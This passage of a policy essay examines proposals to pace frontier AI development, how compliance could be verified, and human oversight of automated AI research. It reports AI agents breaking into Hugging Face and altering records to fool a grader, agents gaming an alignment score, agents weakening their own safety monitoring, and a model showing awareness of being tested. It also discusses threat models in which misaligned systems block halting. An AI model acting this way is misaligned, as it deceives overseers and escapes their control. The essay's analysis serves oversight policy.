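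Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. One is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing role in building the next generation. The other is a July incident described in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model on its ability to exploit software flaws. The agents communicated through a shared software repository and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, to look for answers. To fool the automated grader, they also altered records of what they had done. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet.

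His plan has three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine its training processes as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
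- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei's third step would begin with narrow deals, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. A shared speed limit on recursive self-improvement might follow. He also wants to keep advanced chips from China because he expects a wider American lead over the next three to five years to leave more room to negotiate. But Chinese leaders may see little reason to accept a limit that preserves a lead the United States gained by denying them chips. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times calling the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

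### Supporters and opponents

Sam Altman agreed that the pace of frontier AI development needs to be managed and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business, wrote "Dario is right" (NDTV's *What Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk Have Said About AI 'Doom'*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto. None of these statements commits anyone to a particular pace. Musk added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Holding back releases would do little to slow AI-driven AI research, because companies use their unreleased models for it.

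President Trump rejected a slowdown within two days, citing the contest with China and telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). Nvidia's Jensen Huang told a conference, "Run as fast as you can" (Slashdot, *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development*, 2026). In *AI #188*, thezvi explains that Huang regards safety as an engineering problem and expects companies to solve it, as chipmakers have to. This argument is weaker for AI than for chips, because a chipmaker can specify in advance what a correct chip does.

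Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that companies already have strong incentives to make their systems safe. He cited Meta's delay of its Muse agent, which Meta made without asking rivals to do the same (The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*). That incentive is strongest for faults that would embarrass the company at launch and weaker for risks that fall mostly on other people.

### What companies and governments have done since

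The Indian Express reports that OpenAI had already slowed its scaling for a time and paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run after its own incidents. The White House accord of 29 September committed its six signatories to regular meetings on industry standards, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Competitors who agree to produce less may break antitrust law, but thezvi interprets the accord as permission to agree on safety standards. The White House also took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his second essay on 30 November.

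In that essay he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Freedom Bunker reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by then, and that it has paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at spotting misuse. Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate* reports that Anthropic has also postponed internal use of one advanced model and plans to move another 100 employees into safety and security work.

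The six-week delay is only a small part of the year or two that Amodei hoped for. The industry as a whole has not visibly slowed either. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* notes that Anthropic kept announcing more powerful models after the September essay.

Anthropic has also introduced a waiting period. For 14 days after training, a model that advances the frontier may not work on future models, except on safety. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

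### What inspectors would have to count

Favaro and Clark distinguish detecting a violation from verifying compliance, which is harder. An inspector can detect a violation by finding one secret training run, but to verify compliance, the inspector has to be confident that there are none anywhere.

| Activity to count | What outsiders can see | How a company could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Large data centres, chip purchases, electricity use | Spread the run over several sites, or record it as work for customers |
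| Reinforcement learning | The same buildings and chips | The model spends much of the run generating text, as it does when serving customers |
| Experiments | Very little | Each one is small and resembles ordinary testing |
| Research by AI agents | Very little | Run the agents on chips assigned to products |

Limits on compute also weaken as algorithms improve. Suppose governments want to ban training any model more capable than one trained with 10²⁶ calculations today. If algorithms become four times as efficient each year, governments have to cut the limit by three-quarters each year, and inspectors have to find ever smaller training runs. The next table assumes 90-day runs on chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second and draw 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

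| Years from now | Largest permitted run | Chips that could reach the limit | Power they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ calculations | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| 1 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 8,000 | 11 megawatts |
| 2 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2,000 | 2.8 megawatts |
| 3 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 500 | 0.7 megawatts |

A 45-megawatt site is conspicuous, but a 0.7-megawatt one is easy to miss among ordinary data centres. If governments instead left the limit at 10²⁶, a legal run three years from now would be worth 64 times as much as one today.

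Efficiency might improve more slowly if the agreement also restricted experiments. If it improved 1.5-fold a year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues cite for small-scale models, a forbidden run would still need about 9,500 chips after three years. Restricting experiments would therefore make large runs easier to police, but experiments are among the hardest activities to observe from outside.

An agreement could limit results instead of compute. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI proposed using the pretraining loss of companies' models as a measure for pacing. A loss limit would cover gains from better algorithms as well as from bigger training runs. But OpenAI's o3 was far more capable than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, so a company could obey the limit and still advance through reinforcement learning. A broad set of benchmarks would detect such advances, provided the company disclosed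 its best internal model and did not train it to do badly on the tests. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI research, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers "pacing" to "pause" as a goal.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the US government to speed up work on verification technology that parties who distrust each other could use. According to thezvi in *AI #189*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic grant-maker, has offered a prize of $5 million to $20 million for ways to help AI companies inspect each other.

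### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators working inside a company can see much of what satellites and power meters miss. They can read experiment logs, see what agents are working on and ask staff why a cluster is busy. This is why Amodei regards embedded evaluators as the key step for verifying any commitment on the pace of development.

Anthropic says an evaluator needs expertise, independence, enough access and freedom to publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The company gives evaluators three levels of access. At the lowest, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, does narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. At the middle level, evaluators see more and can publish without approval. Only METR has the highest level, which is similar to an employee's access, and it has had six people inside Anthropic since October.

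Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026) reports that even METR's six evaluators cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. These exclusions are understandable, but they affect quantities that an agreement on pace would have to cover. Without customer data, evaluators will find it harder to confirm that chips listed as serving customers are doing so. They can measure a gain in efficiency without seeing the architecture, but may not be able to tell where it came from. thezvi thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has fully delivered the employee-like access it promised.

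Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would spend most of their time keeping up with documents (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). METR's earlier study of Anthropic's acceleration supports his objection, since it took about 11 weeks to answer one set of questions about one company. Confirming that nothing forbidden is happening is a larger job and has to continue indefinitely.

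Evaluators also need money, and they need company employees to feel safe answering their questions. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that nobody has settled who should pay evaluators. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed one man's claim that colleagues were now afraid to speak up, and said it was completing contracts with assessors.

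### The missile treaty as a precedent

Favaro and Clark cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty as evidence that rivals can verify limits on a complex technology. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty in December 1987. It banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by mid-1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them.

Inspectors had to distinguish permitted items from forbidden ones that looked similar. A Soviet factory at Votkinsk kept making a permitted long-range missile whose first stage resembled that of a banned one. American inspectors lived beside the factory, watched its gates and could X-ray what came out. AI inspectors would have a similar task in distinguishing a training run from a model serving customers on identical chips, but the forbidden product does not have to leave a data centre through a gate they can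 watch.

The differences mostly make AI harder to verify. The INF Treaty set the number of missiles at zero, so finding a single one proved a violation, while an agreement on pace would allow training up to some level. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them, which isn't possible with a physical object like a missile. Better designs also make it four times cheaper each year to train an equally capable model, and missiles don't get cheaper that quickly. Finally, the treaty had two parties, and each government controlled its own missiles, whereas several private companies in at least two countries train frontier models.

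Favaro and Clark say that such regimes took decades to build. The INF talks took six years, from 1981 to 1987, including a break of more than a year, but the negotiators could draw on satellites and arms-control agreements from the 1970s. AI has no such foundation. The INF Treaty's on-site inspections ended in 2001, as planned, while its ban continued. The United States later accused Russia of deploying a banned missile, which Russia denied, and withdrew in 2019. An AI agreement would need inspections for as long as its limits lasted.

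### Trigger, end condition and judge

Favaro and Clark say that a credible pause must specify what starts it, what ends it and who decides. Existing proposals specify these only in part.

- **Trigger:** Fist and colleagues suggest setting thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. A threshold based on pace alone would invite disputes, since METR's plausible range for Anthropic's acceleration ran from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. A waiting period avoids much of this because it begins whenever a company finishes training a frontier model, though someone has to decide which models count.
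- **End condition:** A fixed date is easy to verify but may arrive before the safety work is done. A condition such as "until the model is safe" could last indefinitely, because researchers do not agree on a test for it. Amodei's 60 to 90 days combines the two, with a set period that an agency can extend.
- **Judge:** Anthropic alone decides when its six-week delay ends. For a law, Amodei proposes independent testing and government authority to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. An agreement between countries would need a judge that both sides trusted, and no such body exists for AI.

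An agreement also has to specify what companies may do in the meantime. Fist and colleagues propose moving resources from the riskiest research to safety work and spreading the benefits of existing AI. They are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks.

### Objections and replies

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he worries that slowing down would help less cautious developers. Favaro and Clark were more open to a pause in their June essay, where they wanted the world to have the option. thezvi asks Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. Better verification could resolve his objection if the only problem is that others would continue, but not if he would want to continue anyway for the sake of the benefits.

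Others suspect **a commercial motive**. A slowdown protects whoever is ahead, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race. The American Conservative predicts a cartel in which only established companies can afford to comply with the rules. It adds that a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, which funds METR, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. It also reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture, another evaluator, $1 billion over five years. These are good reasons to let someone other than the companies choose and pay the evaluators, but they do not show that the proposal is wrong, because a policy can benefit Anthropic and still reduce risk. Rules that applied only to the largest training runs would spare most small companies, at least until better algorithms let them train equally capable models.

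A slowdown would mean **lost benefits**. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and critics on ChinaTalk's podcast listed delayed cancer cures among the harms of an 18-month pause. Medical researchers could still use existing models during a slowdown of frontier training, so the loss is the difference between what those models can do and what their successors would have done. That difference could be large if a successor would have solved problems that present models cannot.

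Critics also see a contradiction in Anthropic's behaviour. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, which includes compute deals worth $500 billion, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, the end of Anthropic's commitment to stop alone if necessary, and a draft federal bill that would have overridden parts of state law. Amodei replied by citing decisions that had cost the company money, such as delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

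A company can want everyone to slow down and still race until they do without contradicting itself, since slowing alone would lose it the lead and gain little time. This argument justifies the research spending better than it justifies the draft bill, because weaker state laws would not help Anthropic keep up with competitors. Amodei now opposes broadly overriding state law. The compute deals also make the offer to slow down if others do less credible, because a company with such large bills would lose more by pausing.

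Some critics consider the proposals far too weak. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, wants an immediate and indefinite international moratorium on frontier development. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. A ban on frontier training would be simpler to define than a speed limit, just as the INF Treaty's total ban on a class of missiles was simpler to define than a cap. But it would face the same problem of hidden training runs, and it would give each party more to gain by cheating.

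### Slowing down in each scenario

If AI progress stalled, there would be little to slow down, so the case for an agreement would be weak, but companies would also give up little by signing one. Governments could use the time to test inspection methods while mistakes mattered less.

In the human-directed scenario, a waiting period before new models are used in research would mainly give people time to understand them before relying on them. Suppose a company trains a new model every 180 days, and each makes research 20% faster than the last. Keeping the new model out of research for 14 days would reduce the progress made in those 180 days by about 1%, and 90 days would reduce it by about 8%. These losses are small enough to accept, but they also mean the rule would hardly slow AI down. Anyone who wants an extra year or two in this scenario would need direct limits on training or research.

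Under full automation, the same rule could have a much larger effect. If a model could build its successor in 10 days, a company could go through 36 generations a year. A 14-day wait before each new model started work would reduce that to 15, and a 90-day wait to fewer than four. Older models could continue their research during the wait, so progress would not stop. A company might also try to avoid the wait by dividing an improvement into many small updates and claiming that none of them advanced the frontier.

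A slowdown would also be hardest to verify under full automation. A project that needs hundreds of researchers is hard to keep secret, because any of them might report it. If AI agents do the work, only a few people need to know about it. Inspectors would also have to rely on logs that the agents may be able to alter, as OpenAI's agents altered their records in July.

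## Who sets research direction as automation grows

The human-directed scenario lasts as long as people choose what AI systems work on, but that choice can be nominal. A person has **formal control** over a decision if it requires their approval, and **effective control** if they also understand the options, have time to judge them and can refuse.

A company can lose effective control of its research without changing any rules. In its June essay, Anthropic quotes an employee who described days when everything breaks for no clear reason and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". This is only one person's account, but someone who has lost track of the work in this way still gives the instructions and approves the results. The right to reject a proposal also means little in practice if rejecting it would leave expensive chips idle and the reviewer has nothing better to run on them.

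### Reviewing 100 experiments, then 10,000

Suppose ten researchers each spend six hours a day reviewing experiments that AI agents propose. Together they have 3,600 minutes a day for review. Each proposal has one reviewer, and a careful review takes about half an hour. Suppose also that 1% of the proposals have a serious flaw.

| Proposals a day | What the researchers read | Time for each one they read | Proposals nobody reads |
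|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | All of them | 36 minutes | 0 |
| 10,000 | All of them | 22 seconds | 0 |
| 10,000 | A random 100 | 36 minutes | 9,900 |
| 10,000 | The 189 that an AI reviewer flags | 19 minutes | 9,811 |

In the second row, the researchers approve every experiment but have effective control over almost none, because 22 seconds is only enough time to read a title and a sentence or two.

Reviewing only a random sample would restore the time available for each review, but the sample would include only about one of the day's 100 flawed proposals. After a month the company would have a fair idea of how often its agents propose bad experiments, though it would still have only a 1% chance of stopping any particular one.

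The last row assumes that the AI reviewer flags 90 of the 100 flawed proposals and 1% of the sound ones. Using the reviewer is far better than sampling, but how much it helps depends on the rate of false alarms. If it flagged 10% of the sound proposals, people would have 1,080 to read and about three minutes for each. The ten flawed proposals it misses are also hard to find. Someone who checked 100 unflagged proposals every day would find one about every ten days.

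An AI reviewer may also share the blind spots of the AI that made the proposals. NDTV Profit's *'AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats'* (2026) reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, recommends that a separate model or another independent check verify any high-impact action. Using different models makes shared errors less likely but can't rule them out.

The researchers could instead stop reviewing individual experiments, just as the head of a large laboratory has never approved every one. If the ten people chose 20 research programmes and let the agents pick the 500 experiments in each, they could together spend three hours a day on each programme. They would keep effective control over which problems the company pursues, provided the agents reported their progress accurately.

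People would have to rely heavily on such reports. In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) estimates that 10,000 agents would produce about a trillion tokens a day, while 1,000 people reading full time would get through about 100 million words, or roughly one part in 10,000 of that output. If the world's AI compute keeps growing at its recent pace, the fraction would fall to about one in a million within four years.

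These figures overstate the problem, because much of the output would be routine code and false starts that no supervisor would read from a human colleague. But at this volume, an AI would have to decide what goes into the summaries. Lermen also points out that people tend to stop double-checking an automated process once its first few results are right. And agents looking for efficiency might design models that reason in internal numbers instead of words, which would leave human and AI monitors with less to read and could weaken supervision of all the agents' later choices.

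### Whether competition pushes people out

Some people expect the human-directed scenario to be a brief stage on the way to full automation. Every decision left to people takes time, so a company that hands it to AI moves faster. Its rivals then have to do the same or fall behind. No one ever decides to give up control, because companies hand over only one kind of decision at a time, usually one that AI already makes about as well as people do.

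The incentive to hand more research to AI grows as people do less of it. Suppose AI does its part of the research 100 times as fast as people would. By Amdahl's law, when people do half of the work, handing over another percentage point of the total makes the research about 2% faster overall. The same step makes it 20% faster when people do 5% of the work, and 50% faster when they do 2%.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the AI companies' position to a game in which each player does better by defecting, although all of them would prefer that nobody did. The same logic could apply outside AI companies. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thezvi quotes a paper arguing that people could lose their influence even if no AI ever sought power, because machines would become the more competitive choice for almost every role,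 including making decisions.

The argument assumes that human decisions are the bottleneck. If an experiment occupies a company's chips for six days, people can spend an afternoon of that time choosing the next one without delaying anything. Human direction therefore slows research little when compute is the bottleneck, but much more when research can advance by thinking alone.

Companies also have reasons of their own to keep people in charge.

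- **Liability.** Nobody can sue or fine a model, so customers, courts and regulators look for a responsible person or company. In October 2026 President Trump's AI task force warned developers that they must report and fix security incidents or face unspecified consequences, according to NDTV's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Calls For 'Emergency Brake' On Advanced AI*.
- **Security.** An agent that can launch training runs and hand out compute is a valuable target for attackers, and can do a lot of damage if it misbehaves.
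- **Trusted results.** A false finding that gets into a large training run can waste months. The agents that Wen and colleagues set to work on an alignment problem found several ways to raise their score without solving it.
- **Judgment.** If people remain better at choosing problems, a company that stops using them will fall behind, and competition will favour human direction. The tests of AI research judgment so far leave this open.

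Liability mostly gives companies a reason to keep formal control, since a court can still hold a person responsible for signing off after a 22-second review. Security is a reason to limit what agents may do, but a company can limit their permissions without understanding their work. Only the need for trusted results and a human advantage in judgment give a company a commercial reason to keep effective control, and both reasons weaken as models improve. If competition were the only influence, the most likely outcome would be a long period in which people approve more research over time and understand it less.

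Company leaders could also choose to hold back. OpenAI had planned a fully autonomous research system by March 2028, but its leaders wrote in June 2026 of people and AI working in "tandem", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. Business Report's *OpenAI's AI agents are now outworking humans* says the company still hoped in September to meet its 2028 goal of an automated AI researcher. OpenAI's tone has changed, but the company has not yet given up anything that an outsider could observe.

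### The dispute of November 2026

In November, AI executives argued in public about how much authority people should ever give up. Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea" and said that curing cancer in exchange for all human agency and control was "a terrible sales pitch". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", though neither he nor Altman named Anthropic.

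Three days later, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that the two were rebuking a view common inside Anthropic. People familiar with the company's internal discussions told Mills that some employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems when it can do so safely. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, and see little reason for people to keep driving once the statistics show that AI is safer.

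Mills also collected earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, who said in February that people would want to hand decisions to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In 2024 Amodei said AI systems could become principal investigators, who lead research projects and tell others what to do. He has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has often called for human control of AI and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

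Amodei answered the same day in a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces. He called it absurd to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have always said it makes faster and better decisions, and that the case against them "applies word for word against governance by AI".

Anthropic's CEO distinguished governing society from completing a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and said he had mixed views on automating tasks. He gave AI that builds its own successors as one example of automation that might need limits. Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models on its own "without meaningful human supervision or understanding". The CEO also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling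 much the same products as Anthropic. Axios stood by its report, according to Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

Amodei, Altman and Wang say nearly the same thing about who should govern society. Amodei's denial doesn't establish what his employees think, since he spoke for himself. Dean Ball, a policy writer who is now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that the view is extremely common among people who work on AI safety, and that some of them hold it as a prediction they don't welcome.

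The executives have said much less publicly about who should direct AI research. Amodei comes closest with his phrase about supervision and understanding, which requires more than a person's approval. But as The Straits Times notes, he did not say where the line should be, and Anthropic states in its own stock-market filing that each new Claude "directly accelerates development of the next".

### Microsoft's draft code and the emergency brake

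On 14 September 2026, Microsoft's AI division published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in an attempt to define what human control requires of a model. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) lists the code's main requirements. A model must accept any attempt to interrupt, correct or shut it down. It may not set goals on its own initiative, give itself more access, hide its actions from human auditors or keep working after its authorisation runs out.

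Microsoft's draft code ranks above the instructions of the company that deploys the model, which rank above those of the user. If a model can finish a task only by breaking the code, it must leave the task unfinished. Microsoft says it will accept less "generality, autonomy or capability" as a result, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft joins AI firms calling for caution with cutting-edge models*. Business Standard's *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control* reports that the draft would also require models to communicate in ways people can understand. A model that reasoned only in internal numbers might have trouble complying.

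Taken literally, the ban on models setting their own goals rules out full automation, which by definition includes choosing what to research. But the ban's effect depends on how broad a task people may authorise, because a model told to "make the next model better" can choose thousands of research questions without going outside its task.

The code is also untested. Microsoft has not trained any current model on it and expects a revised version to guide development from 2027. The company hopes to catch up with the best models by then, so it does not yet know how much the restrictions would hold back a company at the frontier.

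In October, Nadella proposed putting the controls outside the model. He thinks companies should assume that a model is compromised and contain it from the start. An authorised person should always be able to pause it or shut it down in the middle of a task, and the model should not be able to grant itself permissions. He describes this as separating "the supply of intelligence from the authority over it", according to NDTV. That month OpenAI reported that some of its own agents had weakened the safety monitoring around them, which is a good reason to put controls where agents cannot reach them.

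An emergency brake lets a person end a project but does not help them choose a better one. The person also has to know when to use it, which brings back the problem of the 10,000 experiments. A brake works best against sudden, visible trouble, such as an agent breaking into another company's servers, and worst against research that gradually shifts towards problems nobody would have chosen.

### Who oversees the people in charge

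Even if people keep effective control, very few of them may hold it. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI expects a data centre to be able to do the work of a company like OpenAI or Google, with people setting the goals. A handful of people could then do what once took a huge organisation, which he says creates "extremely concentrated power that's in some ways unprecedented", as The Decoder reports.

A large workforce limits what its leaders can do, even if nobody designed it to. A project that needs 5,000 researchers depends on their willingness to work on it, and any of them can object, resign or talk to a journalist. If 20 people and a data centre can do the same work, the leaders need the consent of only those 20. Concern about concentrated control of AI predates automated research. Fortune (2026) reports that in 2023 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio called control of AI by a few companies the "number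 two problem", after the risk to humanity's existence.

Obedient models could make the concentration worse, because a model that always accepts correction from authorised people strengthens whoever authorises them. If a model can refuse some orders, it restrains its owners but also leaves them with less control over it. Microsoft's draft tries to combine obedience and refusal by requiring models to accept shutdown from the people in charge but refuse to help with persecution or mass surveillance of civilians, whatever a customer wants. This protects the public from Microsoft's customers more than from Microsoft itself, which writes the rules and can change them.

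Amodei says he worries about AI companies seizing power, including his own, Anthropic. When a CBS interviewer asked him in September whether he would give up the technology to the government, he said he feared abuse by a single government as much as by a single company. He preferred some kind of joint oversight by several elected governments, which he thought would take years to build. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, which quotes the interview, objects that a democratic process would start with the question of whether to build such systems at all. Anthropic once asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave, but the company decided what to do with their answers.

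The objection is fair about legitimacy, but it doesn't settle what to do about the companies that already have the models. The outside evaluators now working at Anthropic are a start, but they mainly examine risks from the models and the company's safety practices. Overseeing the people in charge would require other records, such as who may instruct the research agents, what those people asked for and which projects received the compute. Someone outside the chain of command would also need the power to act on those records.

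### Goals and halting under full automation

Under full automation, people would set the initial goals, but the systems would have to interpret them. For example, an instruction to make models more capable and keep them safe doesn't specify how much capability to give up for how much safety. Each generation of systems would settle such questions for the next, and after a few generations the working goal could be one that no person had considered.

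People would still own the data centres and could cut their power, but they might not do so in time. A company that halted its research would give up its lead, and it might have no clear evidence that anything was wrong. Lermen thinks the option of halting could disappear. Developers can now return to an earlier model, retrain a bad one or pause, but a misaligned system might prevent all three if it were far more capable than people. This depends on the system becoming that capable before anyone notices the misalignment, so the decision to halt matters most when halting still seems premature.

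### Alignment from one model to the next

Optimists expect automation to give alignment research the same large increase in labour as other work. Wen and colleagues' agents have already outperformed two human researchers on one alignment problem. Models that are already well aligned could find and fix flaws in their successors, passing on better methods each time. Amodei calls AI an "incredibly valuable tool" for alignment research but adds that people may not be able to trust its work.

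On the pessimistic account, the same labour would speed up capability research much more. Lermen argues that a model can't fake high performance on a test with known answers, so agents always have a clear target when they try to make models more capable. But honesty and willingness to accept correction are hard even to define. A reliable AI overseer would help, but building one is itself an unsolved alignment problem.

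Some employees of the companies share this pessimism. Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. He believes the company is trying its best but does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports.

Small differences between model generations could determine which account is right. Suppose a model seriously misbehaves in one task out of 10,000 and a company goes through 36 generations in a year. The rate falls to about one in 440,000 if each generation misbehaves 10% less often than the last, but rises to about one in 320 if each misbehaves 10% more often.

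Anthropic admits that people may be unable to build the tools to tell which of these trends they are on. A company would have to observe about eight million tasks from each model, and judge every one correctly, to distinguish a rate of one in 10,000 from a rate 10% higher with reasonable confidence. Anthropic's agents already make far more decisions than that, so judging them correctly is harder than collecting enough of them.

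Tests also become less informative as models get better at recognising them. Lermen cites Anthropic's measurements of Claude Mythos, in which mentions of being tested appeared in about 1% of transcripts, while probes of the model's internal workings detected signs of awareness of being tested in 29%. When researchers suppressed this awareness, misbehaviour rose modestly.

Companies could have an older model, whose behaviour people had long studied, check each new one. This would stop errors from passing unnoticed down a chain of models that each approve their own successor. But each new generation would be more capable relative to the checker, so the checker would face a harder version of the problem that Wen and colleagues gave their agents, in which a weaker model has to supervise a stronger one.
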